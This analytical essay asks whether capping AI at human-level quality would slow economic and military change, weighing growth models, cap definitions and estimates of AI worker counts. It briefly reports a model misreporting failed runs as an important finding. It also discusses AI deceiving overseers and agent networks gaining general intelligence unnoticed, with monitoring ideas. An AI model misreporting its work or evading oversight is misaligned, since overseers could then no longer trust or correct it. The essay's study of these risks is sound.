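# Does capping AI at human quality slow economic and military change?

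## What human-bounded AI is meant to achieve, and why numbers raise a doubt

Human-bounded AI is AI that its builders deliberately limit to roughly human ability. The idea comes from AI safety research, where a central worry is that a system far more capable than its makers could pursue aims they never intended, and that they would fail to notice in time or to stop it. Some researchers would address this worry by keeping AI at a level where people can still follow and correct it. A *quality cap* is any rule or design that keeps each AI system at or below human ability without limiting how many systems run.

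Models of economic growth give reason to doubt another benefit one might expect from capping AI at human quality, which is that the economy and the balance of military power would keep changing at about the pace people are used to. In those models, growth depends heavily on how much labour there is and how quickly it can increase. Software of human ability could increase it quickly, because a company can run as many copies as it has chips for.

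### Why hold AI to human ability

Human-bounded AI is appealing partly because people could follow its reasoning. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that training adjusts automatically, and their makers usually cannot say why a network gave a particular answer. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a safety proposal from the AI company Conjecture, uses the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody understands it, and the company wants less of it. In its example, a chess program should play well for the same reasons a strong human player does, so that an engineer can see how it reached a conclusion.

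Human-like systems should also fail in human-like ways. Societies have long dealt with people who make mistakes, cut corners or lie, and have built audits, contracts and courts to handle them. Conjecture argues that ordinary law cannot handle advanced AI because the law relies on unstated limits to what anyone can do, and nobody can guarantee that the AI will stay within them. The company claims only that people's faults are familiar and the damage usually stays within bounds, not that people are especially trustworthy.

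Capping AI at human quality is also meant to make it less likely to outwit its overseers, who can check a plan only if they understand it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the ability to deceive people grows with general cognitive ability and computing resources. A system no cleverer than its overseer should therefore be less able to hide what it is doing.

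### Two routes to a human bound

One way to cap AI at human quality is imitation, in which engineers train a system to predict what a person would do next and then let it act on the prediction. The human ceiling appeals to anyone who wants a cap, though researchers looking for powerful AI long regarded it as the method's main defect. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that any superhuman performance typically comes from carrying out human actions faster and more reliably. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise finds no reason to think that pure imitation would make a model more capable than the people it copies.

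Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the fullest safety case for this route in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who gained it would accept extinction. A machine that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should imitate well. They also rebut six counterarguments, most of which involve a goal-seeking process inside the imitator taking over its behaviour. Their conclusion is about extinction, though, and has little bearing on the pace of change, since an imitator that does only what a person might do could still do an enormous amount of work.

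Earlier formal work has a similar gap. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) start from the aim that events should unfold much as they would have if the human demonstrator had been acting all along. This is a sensible standard for one imitator and one demonstrator, but it is harder to say what it means for a million imitators at once, because no human has demonstrated how to act as a million people.

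It is also unclear whether imitation limits ability. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers train language models on nearly everything people have written, so the models can draw on more knowledge than any one person has. They can also use search programs and other software tools, and act on their plans much faster than a person can. Today's leading systems are also not pure imitators. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers start with a model that only predicts, then train it further by rewarding good results and penalising it for straying too far from the original. Their analysis indicates that this penalty does not reliably limit behaviour.

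The other route is Conjecture's proposal, cognitive emulation. Engineers would build a system from parts they understand, reproducing the logic of human thought without simulating the brain, and would keep track of any parts they could not explain. Conjecture hopes they could then predict the system's abilities and keep them in the human range. It concedes that this is a slower way to build general AI. Because Conjecture withheld most technical details, the proposal is better evidence of what people want from a bound than of whether anyone can build one.

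Either route would have to deal with AI's uneven abilities. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly Google DeepMind researchers, call a system "human-level" if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to exceed people on many tasks, because present models already do. The recent AI achievements they list include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. A strict cap would have to remove some abilities that AI already has.

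### Four meanings of "more powerful"

What an effective cap would achieve depends on what "more powerful AI" means. The phrase covers at least four things: better thinking, faster thinking, more copies and cheaper copies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made most of these distinctions in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms of intelligence beyond the human level. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, compares them to ways of being a better baker, such as baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

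*Better thinking* corresponds to what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, and it is what a quality cap is meant to limit. A mind with quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, however many of them try and however long they take. Its advantage over humans is usually compared to the advantage humans have over other animals.

*Faster thinking* corresponds to speed superintelligence, a mind that does what a human mind does, but much faster. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can already process several books in seconds.

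*More copies* lead towards collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects working together. It suits jobs that divide into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Adding copies has a different effect from adding speed, though the two are easy to confuse. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

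*Cheaper copies* have no separate place in Bostrom's scheme, but the cost of running each copy determines how many a given budget buys. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, even with no gain in quality, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the likely result "Cognitive Industrialization", the spread of cheap, standardised mental work through the economy, and they expect it even if the best models stop improving. These projections extrapolate a recent trend that could slow, and more advanced models might need far more computing for each task.

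Quality caps are open to doubt because they limit how well an AI thinks, but not how fast it runs, how many copies exist or how much it costs. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to argue that together they would fall short of superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues suggest that self-replication alone might take an imitation-trained system past human capabilities, partly because copies can exchange information far faster than people can talk. The writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI systems could be dangerous through sheer numbers, even if they were no smarter than people. Advocates of bounded systems also expect them to bring change. Conjecture hopes to use them for "vastly accelerating" research on AI safety, and systems that could do that could presumably speed up work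 in other fields.

Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually build the others. A large, fast population of AI researchers capped at human quality might therefore work out how to build an uncapped AI, unless the cap also restricts what they may build.

A serious counterargument is that numbers may be a poor substitute for quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research a given stock of chips yields on those tasks. Efficiency gains act like population growth. The standard growth model treats all research effort as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, the researcher who led work on OpenAI's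 first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and if the model is wrong on this point, capping quality does hold research back.

Copies may also add less capability than expected because they need electricity, memory and upkeep, and often local knowledge or permissions that nobody can duplicate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore calls the number of copies an inadequate measure of effective capability. It adds that copies may coordinate unreliably and share the same weaknesses. Human groups gain much of their strength from differences among their members. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether many near-identical models can gain in the same way.

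### When labour can be manufactured

Numbers matter so much to growth because the supply of workers has held it back until now. A factory owner can buy more machines, but with the same number of workers each extra machine adds less than the one before, because somebody has to run it, repair it and decide what to make. The same holds for whole economies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes machines and human labour as complements, meaning that each has always needed the other, so an economy that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people. Investment can double the stock of machines in a few years, but a new worker takes about two decades to raise, and rich societies have not used their wealth to have larger families.

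For much of history, wealth and population were more tightly linked. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes up one influential account from the researcher Tom Davidson, in which this loop made growth accelerate until about 1900, when birth rates stopped rising with income. Since then, population growth has tended to limit economic growth, in these models to at most about 3% a year over long periods.

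AI could restore the loop. An *AI worker* is one running copy of an AI system doing work that a person could do, and anyone with money can get more of them by buying chips and power. Labour then becomes accumulable: investment can increase its supply. Part of what AI workers produce pays for more AI workers. Some of them do research, and since every factory can use a new idea at once, the economy's output may grow faster than its inputs.

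Erdil and Besiroglu's argument for explosive growth requires AI that can substitute for human labour across most tasks, but the AI does not need to be better than human. AI capped at human ability could therefore meet the requirement. It would fall short if the cap in practice kept it below people at some widely needed skill, or if robots still could not do physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu also list regulation, land and energy among the possible limits on growth. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn that the forecast applies economic models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

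### Explosive growth and compressed decades

*Explosive growth* means that world output grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times recent rates. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, in which real world output in a year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and the next year brought it back to 90, output would have grown by 50% but would still be below its earlier peak.

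*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares widely differing forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth. Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise annual world output by about 7% over ten years, which is less than one percentage point of extra growth a year. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considers growth of 30% a year possible by the end of the decade, and perhaps several doublings of output within a year.

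Growth rates like these are easier to grasp as doubling times. At a yearly growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is 35 years at 2%. If 2% is ordinary growth, an economy that doubles in one year has grown as much as it ordinarily would in 35. More generally, one year of growth at rate *g* equals ln(1 + *g*) / ln(1.02) years of ordinary growth.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years | Years of 2% growth in one decade |
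|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 10 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 48 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | 132 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | 350 |

At the threshold of explosive growth, output would grow as much in a decade as it would in about 130 years at 2%. This comparison covers only output. An economy could double its output by making more of the same goods, and inventions can transform daily life while barely affecting output statistics.

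*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a similar thought experiment about technology, compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. The Manhattan Project then begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The speed-up matters because people would not think, meet or vote any faster. For them, it would be like living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

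A quality cap therefore slows change only if it prevents this kind of compression. To judge a proposed cap, we first need to know its exact terms and how many AI workers it would allow. We can then ask how much growth those workers could produce and which bottlenecks might restrain it. The remaining questions are how that growth would affect industry, military power and human supervision, and whether limits on the amount of AI would do more than a quality cap alone.

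## Stating what a cap fixes and what it leaves free

Nobody could enforce a cap at "human level" without specifying which people set the level, which tasks count and how much time the AI gets. Different answers lead to very different caps. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) gives two reasons why the phrase is hard to define. People vary so much at any kind of mental work that no single human level exists. Ability also has many dimensions, so an AI that matches people on some will be far ahead on others and well behind on the rest.

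### Whose level, and at which tasks

The median person is the most cautious standard. Genewein and colleagues use it in their definition of human-level AI, and a regulator could measure it by testing a sample of the public. But the median person cannot read an X-ray or audit a bank, so a literal cap at that level would forbid much of the work that makes AI useful. A more practical standard is the median among people who do the task for a living. This roughly matches Aguirre's grade of "human-competitive" AI, which handles a broad range of tasks about as well as a typical professional.

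A cap at the level of the best expert would permit more. It suits medicine or bridge design, where second-best work can kill people, and someone could still check each piece of work. But applied to many fields at once, the cap would allow a system equal to the best surgeon, the best tax lawyer and the best chip designer. No person has ever had that range of skill, and no single overseer could follow everything the system did. Aguirre calls a system at or above that level "full" AGI (artificial general intelligence) and compares it to a large group of top experts combined.

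The cap could also apply to each task separately or to the average across tasks. A task-by-task cap requires that the quality of an AI's work not exceed the human standard on any task, while an averaging cap requires only that its mean quality not exceed the mean human standard. Suppose the human standard is 100 on each of ten tasks, and an AI scores 80 on nine of them and 280 on the tenth. Its average is exactly 100, so it meets the averaging cap. If the tenth task is breaking into computer systems, the averaging cap allows an AI that is far better than the human standard at a dangerous task.

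A task-by-task cap fits the safety argument better than a cap on average performance, because an AI that outwits its overseer does so at some particular task. But somebody has to list the tasks, and any task left off the list has no cap. An average is also easier for a regulator to calculate, since it can come from existing tests, and it lets developers keep harmless strengths such as quick arithmetic.

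A task-by-task cap might extend even to arithmetic. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), an early proposal of this kind, recommends cutting the computing power available for arithmetic so that an AI does not calculate far better than people do. It aims only to stop abilities from exceeding human ones by several orders of magnitude.

Time also matters, because people can do more in a year than in an afternoon. A commenter on *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, a list of readers' queries about Conjecture's cognitive emulation proposal, asked whether an AI that writes long texts in seconds, day and night, is still within the range of human capabilities. It is if the cap covers only the quality of the finished text, but not if the cap covers what a person could write in the same few seconds.

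A cap that doesn't limit speed is easier to test and avoids wasting expensive chips. Limiting speed as well gives overseers a chance to keep up with any one system, though its owner can often recover the lost output by running more copies.

Human ability also changes over time. Another commenter on the Conjecture proposal observed that people were bad at arithmetic until they had positional number systems, then became surprisingly good at it. A cap tied to what professionals can do with their usual tools would rise as those tools improved, and the tools now include AI. To prevent that, a regulator would have to freeze the standard at some date or specify which tools the human may use.

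One commenter proposed a rule that AI "can't do anything that you couldn't pay an employee to do". This is more practical than most definitions because employers already know roughly what they can hire people to do. But an employer with enough money can pay a thousand employees for ten years, so the rule would permit anything a thousand people could do in a decade. It would have to specify a number of employees and a period of time to limit AI very much.

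### Better than people at theorems, worse at office work

These choices would be easier if AI improved evenly, but in late 2026 one model can exceed a human standard in mathematics and fall short of one in office work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to challenge elite mathematicians. The model also beat a human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments.

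Leading models also have different strengths. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and scores some fields separately. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

The results are different for ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The October test covered six models and 11 tasks. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That is still a failure, because Epoch would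 have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

The mistakes were partly errors of judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. The models generally did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

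Small error rates also compound over long jobs, so a model that does well at each step can still fail often at the whole job. Aguirre points out that a task with 20 steps needs 97% reliability at each step to succeed about half the time, since 0.97^20 is about 0.54.

Newer models still did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and all of them fell short, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. This is a demanding standard from a single small employer, and models are getting closer to meeting it. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

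A broader test suggests that models are catching up fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges find an AI agent's work on a real freelance project at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the Fable models that Epoch tested.

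A task-by-task cap set at professional level would therefore take away some abilities, including parts of mathematics and coding. It would not yet affect most of Epoch's tasks, because the models have not reached that level on them.

As models improve at ordinary work, they could take over a large share of it without exceeding the cap. The abilities that developers would have to remove are more useful for proving theorems and doing other research than for ordinary work. Losing them might well slow science, and defenders of a quality cap can fairly count that in the cap's favour.

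### What three proposals limit

Conjecture's cognitive emulation proposal would bound AI systems to "a human-like regime." To test whether an engineer has built such a system, Conjecture proposes that any arrangement that relies on people should work much as before when emulations replace them. This is a good test of a single replacement, but it does not cover an office that replaces one clerk with ten thousand emulations, because no earlier version of that office exists for comparison. Conjecture adds in a footnote that its designs would "allow the user to limit" the system, so the user would control at least part of the bound.

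Five months later, Conjecture set out stricter terms in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which rules out "uncapped scaling" in favour of libraries of human-level components. It also rules out autonomous agents and swarms, large opaque models, and training a system end to end towards a goal without supervision. A person stays in the loop while a larger system builds a component for each human-level task. Cognitive emulation therefore restricts AI teamwork and independence as well as quality. It is hard to tell how much it would restrict the total amount of AI work, because Conjecture doesn't specify how many components one person may oversee or how closely.

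One commenter on Conjecture's original proposal argued that a single human-level system running at human speed gives its owner little more than hiring someone would. The commenter said a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed would do far more, but would be a completely different system, which Conjecture had not shown how to make safe. Another expected many copies of human-like AI, running around the clock, to add "brain-power" to the economy without changing its incentives. Wei Dai disputed the premise that people know how to build safe institutions out of humans, citing companies racing one another to develop AI.

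*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* also pointed out that a readable AI that learns might later leave the human range. Someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not what it will do at thirty. Conjecture promised a follow-up within a couple of weeks, and a reader later asked whether it still planned one. The later ban on swarms answers part of the criticism about large numbers of copies, but not the question about learning.

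Aguirre's proposal to "close the gates" targets AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Aguirre considers this combination dangerous because it allows software to replace people outright. The proposal would not hold every ability at human level. A chess program could be superhuman because it only plays chess, and a general assistant could be very capable if people kept it under control. Developers who combined all three properties would face strict liability for harm, and the most capable systems would need safety guarantees before anyone built or deployed them.

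Aguirre also proposes hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, partly to stop it from operating too quickly, so the proposal limits speed as well as quality. An ordinary quality cap would allow an AI that does a skilled professional's whole job without help, but such an AI would come close to the combination Aguirre wants to forbid.

Arbital's *Against mimicry* describes a "copycat" AI that imitates its own user. The user is never literally in the AI's situation, so the essay supposes that the user operates the AI by remote control, with the same outputs available. It concludes that the idea is more sensible than it first appears but seriously flawed.

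As a cap, imitation fixes only quality, through the choice of whom to copy.

| Proposal | Ability | Speed | Number of copies | Teams | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive emulation | Human-like range | No stated limit | No stated limit | No swarms | A person in the loop |
| Closing the gates | Superhuman ability allowed in narrow or controlled systems | Limits on computing power | No stated headcount | Controlled tools may combine | Required for powerful general systems |
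| Imitation of workers | Level of the person copied | No limit | No limit | No limit | None required |

### How a team can exceed the cap

The main loophole in any cap on individual systems is that several systems working together may do what none could do alone. Human organisations depend on this. Companies of engineers, for example, routinely design and build airliners that no single engineer could.

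*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies the idea to AI. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent. In the paper's example, one agent receives a request for a financial analysis and divides it up. Another finds company filings, a specialist extracts the revenue figures, and an agent that can run code works out the trends. The first agent then writes the summary, completing an analysis that none of the agents could have produced alone.

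AI teams might also organise themselves better than human ones. Tomašev and colleagues note that one coordinator could in principle deal with every member directly, without layers of management. If the members are copies of one model, their aims may conflict less.

This hypothesis needs some care when applied to a team of capped systems. Tomašev and colleagues begin with agents below human generality and ask whether a network of them could reach it. A quality cap allows each agent to be as good as a person, and the worry is that the team will surpass any person. The financial example does not show this, since a single human analyst could do the whole job. The stronger claim is supported mainly by their comparison with research institutions, which solve problems too broad for any one scholar. The analogy is reasonable but does not prove the claim, and it relies on members having different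 skills, which identical copies would lack.

It would also be hard to judge what a team had done. Suppose 1,000 copies of a capped model search DNA databases for 20 hours and report a new enzyme system. If each copy works without a break at a person's pace, the team does 20,000 hours of work in less than a day, which would take one biologist about ten years.

An inspector enforcing a cap on teams would have to decide how much of that result came from the agents and how much from the people directing them. If biologists chose the databases, told the agents what to look for and picked out the promising results, the discovery may be largely the biologists' work, which the cap was never meant to limit.

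Testing each agent in isolation would miss the problem. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the system they form is safe. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that the network routinely completes but no member can, tracking how difficult those tasks become, and looking for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. They warn that the network may become generally intelligent without a clear moment when this happens. A better coordinating program could also cause the change suddenly, even if none of the agents improved.

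A regulator could extend the cap to teams, but would then need a human standard for them. If the standard were one person, the cap would forbid most useful cooperation, including two agents catching each other's mistakes. A human organisation of the same size would be a fairer standard, but it would permit a great deal. Ten million AI researchers would be allowed to do whatever ten million human researchers could, and we have no example to judge that by, because no laboratory has ever been that large.

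### A test case with two blocs

Suppose two rival blocs of countries, A and B, accept and obey the same quality cap. No AI system may do any task better than a skilled professional in that field could with the usual tools and the same amount of time. Each AI worker therefore operates at roughly human speed, although it can work through the night. Bloc A has 80 million AI workers running at once and Bloc B has 20 million.

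The cap applies to each system separately. Either bloc may add AI workers whenever it can pay for them, organise them into teams of any size, and assign them to weapons, factories or research on AI.

These terms are deliberately strict, which gives the cap a better chance of slowing change. The cap covers every task, so developers cannot make up for weakness in one field with superhuman ability in another. It also limits speed, which many versions would not. If change is still rapid under these terms, a looser quality cap is unlikely to slow it more.

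The case also assumes that AI systems can do all the work of skilled professionals, which they cannot yet do, and that they can be held reliably at that level, which nobody has shown how to do. The combined figure of 100 million is easier to justify. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist, though that estimate is for agents running on cheap models, which may fall well short of professional quality.

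Because the cap makes every AI worker equally good, Bloc A's only advantage at the outset is that it has four times as many.

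## Counting the AI workers a cap would allow

The number of AI workers that can run at the same time comes from a simple division:

*N* = *C* / *c*

Here *C* is the available inference compute, meaning computing power used to run trained AI systems rather than to train them, and *c* is the inference compute that one AI worker needs. A quality cap doesn't hold either constant. *C* grows when people install more chips or move chips from training to running models, and *c* falls when engineers find a way to do work of the permitted quality with less compute.

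Analysts can estimate *C* fairly well from chip sales. Estimating *c* is much harder, because nobody has settled how much computing amounts to one person's labour.

### Four ways to size one worker

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the tasks its models could already do. It started with tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for around 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably used 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could process very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages was about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 19 trillion.

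Epoch AI then needed to estimate how many tokens a person gets through. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and at that rate OpenAI had 80 million AI workers. But a GPT-5 token might accomplish less than a token of human thought. On software tasks collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

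An older method compares chips with the human brain. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the same hardware supports about 116,000 brains, nearly 700 times fewer than the 80 million estimated from thinking speed. Epoch AI puts the gap between its 7 million median and the brain figure at around 500 times, but its own numbers give about 60. Some of the disagreement comes from working hours, since the brain method assumes each brain runs day and night and would allow about 350,000 workers on eight-hour days. The larger problem is that estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and software might need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

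A third way to count AI workers is by price. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's worth of debugging costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer. A company with $1 billion a year to spend could therefore get as much debugging from GPT-5 as 48,000 to 480,000 full-time engineers would do, or hire 4,800 to 9,600 engineers. This method is the most useful one for a single employer. It works badly for a whole country because prices include profits or subsidies, and because the supply of chips limits the number of AI workers whatever the budget.

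The remaining method counts how many agents fit on a chip. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself. It stores a record of everything it has read so far, which takes up memory while it works. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, and that the agents were mostly rereading text. Counting tokens can therefore greatly exaggerate how much new work agents do, and a chip may run out of memory long before it runs out of computing power.

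For this reason, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Nvidia describes a benchmark that counts how many agents a system can serve at a set speed of 20 or 60 tokens a second each. On the DeepSeek V4 Pro model, Nvidia's GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents and the older H200 ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. These are the manufacturer's own results, and a different model would give different numbers.

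None of these methods handles speed well. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which equals 50 million people in thinking time. Those copies would be superintelligent, so a quality cap would forbid them, but any count of capped systems also depends on whether it measures copies or thinking time. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) counts only 6.8 million digital employees worldwide, but suggests that they could produce as much code and documentation as 68 to 680 million people. When operating ordinary desktop software, however, agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people and worked no faster. The number of workers one copy counts as therefore depends on the task, and could range from dozens for drafting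 a report to less than one for filling in forms.

### How many agents the chips of 2025 to 2027 could run

Epoch AI's study of October 2026 uses the memory approach and covers the whole world. Manufacturers cannot make AI chips without high-bandwidth memory, a fast and scarce kind that sits beside the processor. Li and Bye (2026) explain in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the study uses projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to work out how many GB300-equivalent chips they could supply. It then multiplies that number by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind coding tools such as Claude Code.

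Stewart reports that about 30 to 170 million agents could run at once on the most capable models. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the study used a figure close to Nvidia's 57.5 agents per chip for DeepSeek, then 1.9 billion agents would require around 33 million chips, and each chip could run only about one to five agents on a top model.

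To compare agents with employees, we can convert their working hours to *full-time equivalents* of 40 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so an agent that never stops supplies the hours of 168 / 40 = 4.2 full-time workers. The range of 30 to 170 million agents (about 33 to 171 million before rounding) becomes 140 to 720 million full-time equivalents. The 1.9 billion cheaper agents would supply the hours of 8 billion workers. By comparison, Li and Bye put the number of knowledge workers in the United States at 100 million.

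The 100 million AI workers shared between the two blocs would likewise supply the hours of 420 million full-time workers. These are only hours, though. A fuller conversion would be:

full-time equivalents = *N* × 4.2 × share of time spent on useful work × speed relative to a person

A cap that holds each system to human speed sets the last term at one. The share of useful time is harder to estimate. If half the hours go to waiting for other programs, repeating failed attempts or producing work that gets thrown away, the count falls from 420 million to 210 million.

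The study's totals are also too high to use as a forecast without discounting, because they are based on every chip running agents, and companies use many chips for training and experiments. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate was that OpenAI used about 44% of its chips to run models. When Li and Bye calculate possible revenue, they assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers, which they call conservative. At that share, the top models would supply 7 to 34 million agents, or 28 to 144 million full-time equivalents. Running 100 million agents on today's top models would take more than half of the chips even at the favourable end of the range. It would take far fewer chips if models that need less computing power reached the same standard.

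Chips also have to be installed and powered before they can be used. Li and Bye warn that data centre construction and other constraints could delay this, so chips shipped by the end of 2027 may not all be running by then.

Demand for so much AI labour is also uncertain. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye calculate that selling the output of a fifth of the hardware at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Demand would have to grow even faster than it has to avoid a glut of agents. A reader of their article pointed out that prices could also fall, which would make the work easier to sell but bring in less for each hour of it.

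So far, the shortage has been in supply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. This weakens the case for expecting a glut soon, but we can infer little from it about demand for hundreds of millions of workers whose quality can never rise above a cap.

### Why the count grows when quality does not

If a regulator froze AI quality tomorrow, the number of AI workers could still grow, because the cost of any given level of performance keeps falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In their most striking example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions in early 2025 for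 about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, roughly 1/725 of the price.

The average combines a fast early price decline with a slower later one. When AI first reaches a level of performance, the price of that level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. A cap holds AI at one level for years, so the slower rate is the better guide once the cap has been in force for a while. Even at that rate, a fixed budget would buy nearly five times as much work each year as the year before.

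Other researchers find smaller declines. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how the cost of running a whole test for the same performance changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They counted the extra tokens that newer models use, which earlier studies of token prices had missed. Among the models with the best performance for their price, costs fell 5 to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) independently suggested roughly the same range. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 9-fold to 900-fold a year now looks like a poor guide, partly because it didn't account for models that reason at length before they answer.

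The strongest evidence against a rapid fall in prices comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which assembled more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than the price per token fell. Removing tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimated yearly decline by 0.49 log points, about two-thirds of its size.

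These results conflict less than they seem to, because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu follows prices across the market, where many customers use a more expensive model than they need. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two when they included models that were not among the best value. An operator running millions of capped workers would have good reason to use the cheapest adequate model, so the steeper declines are more relevant to a cap. But the cost of answering exam questions is easier to reduce than the cost of doing a job. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries and paying someone to approve the result. Zhu's figure per task is a good reason to take that expectation seriously.

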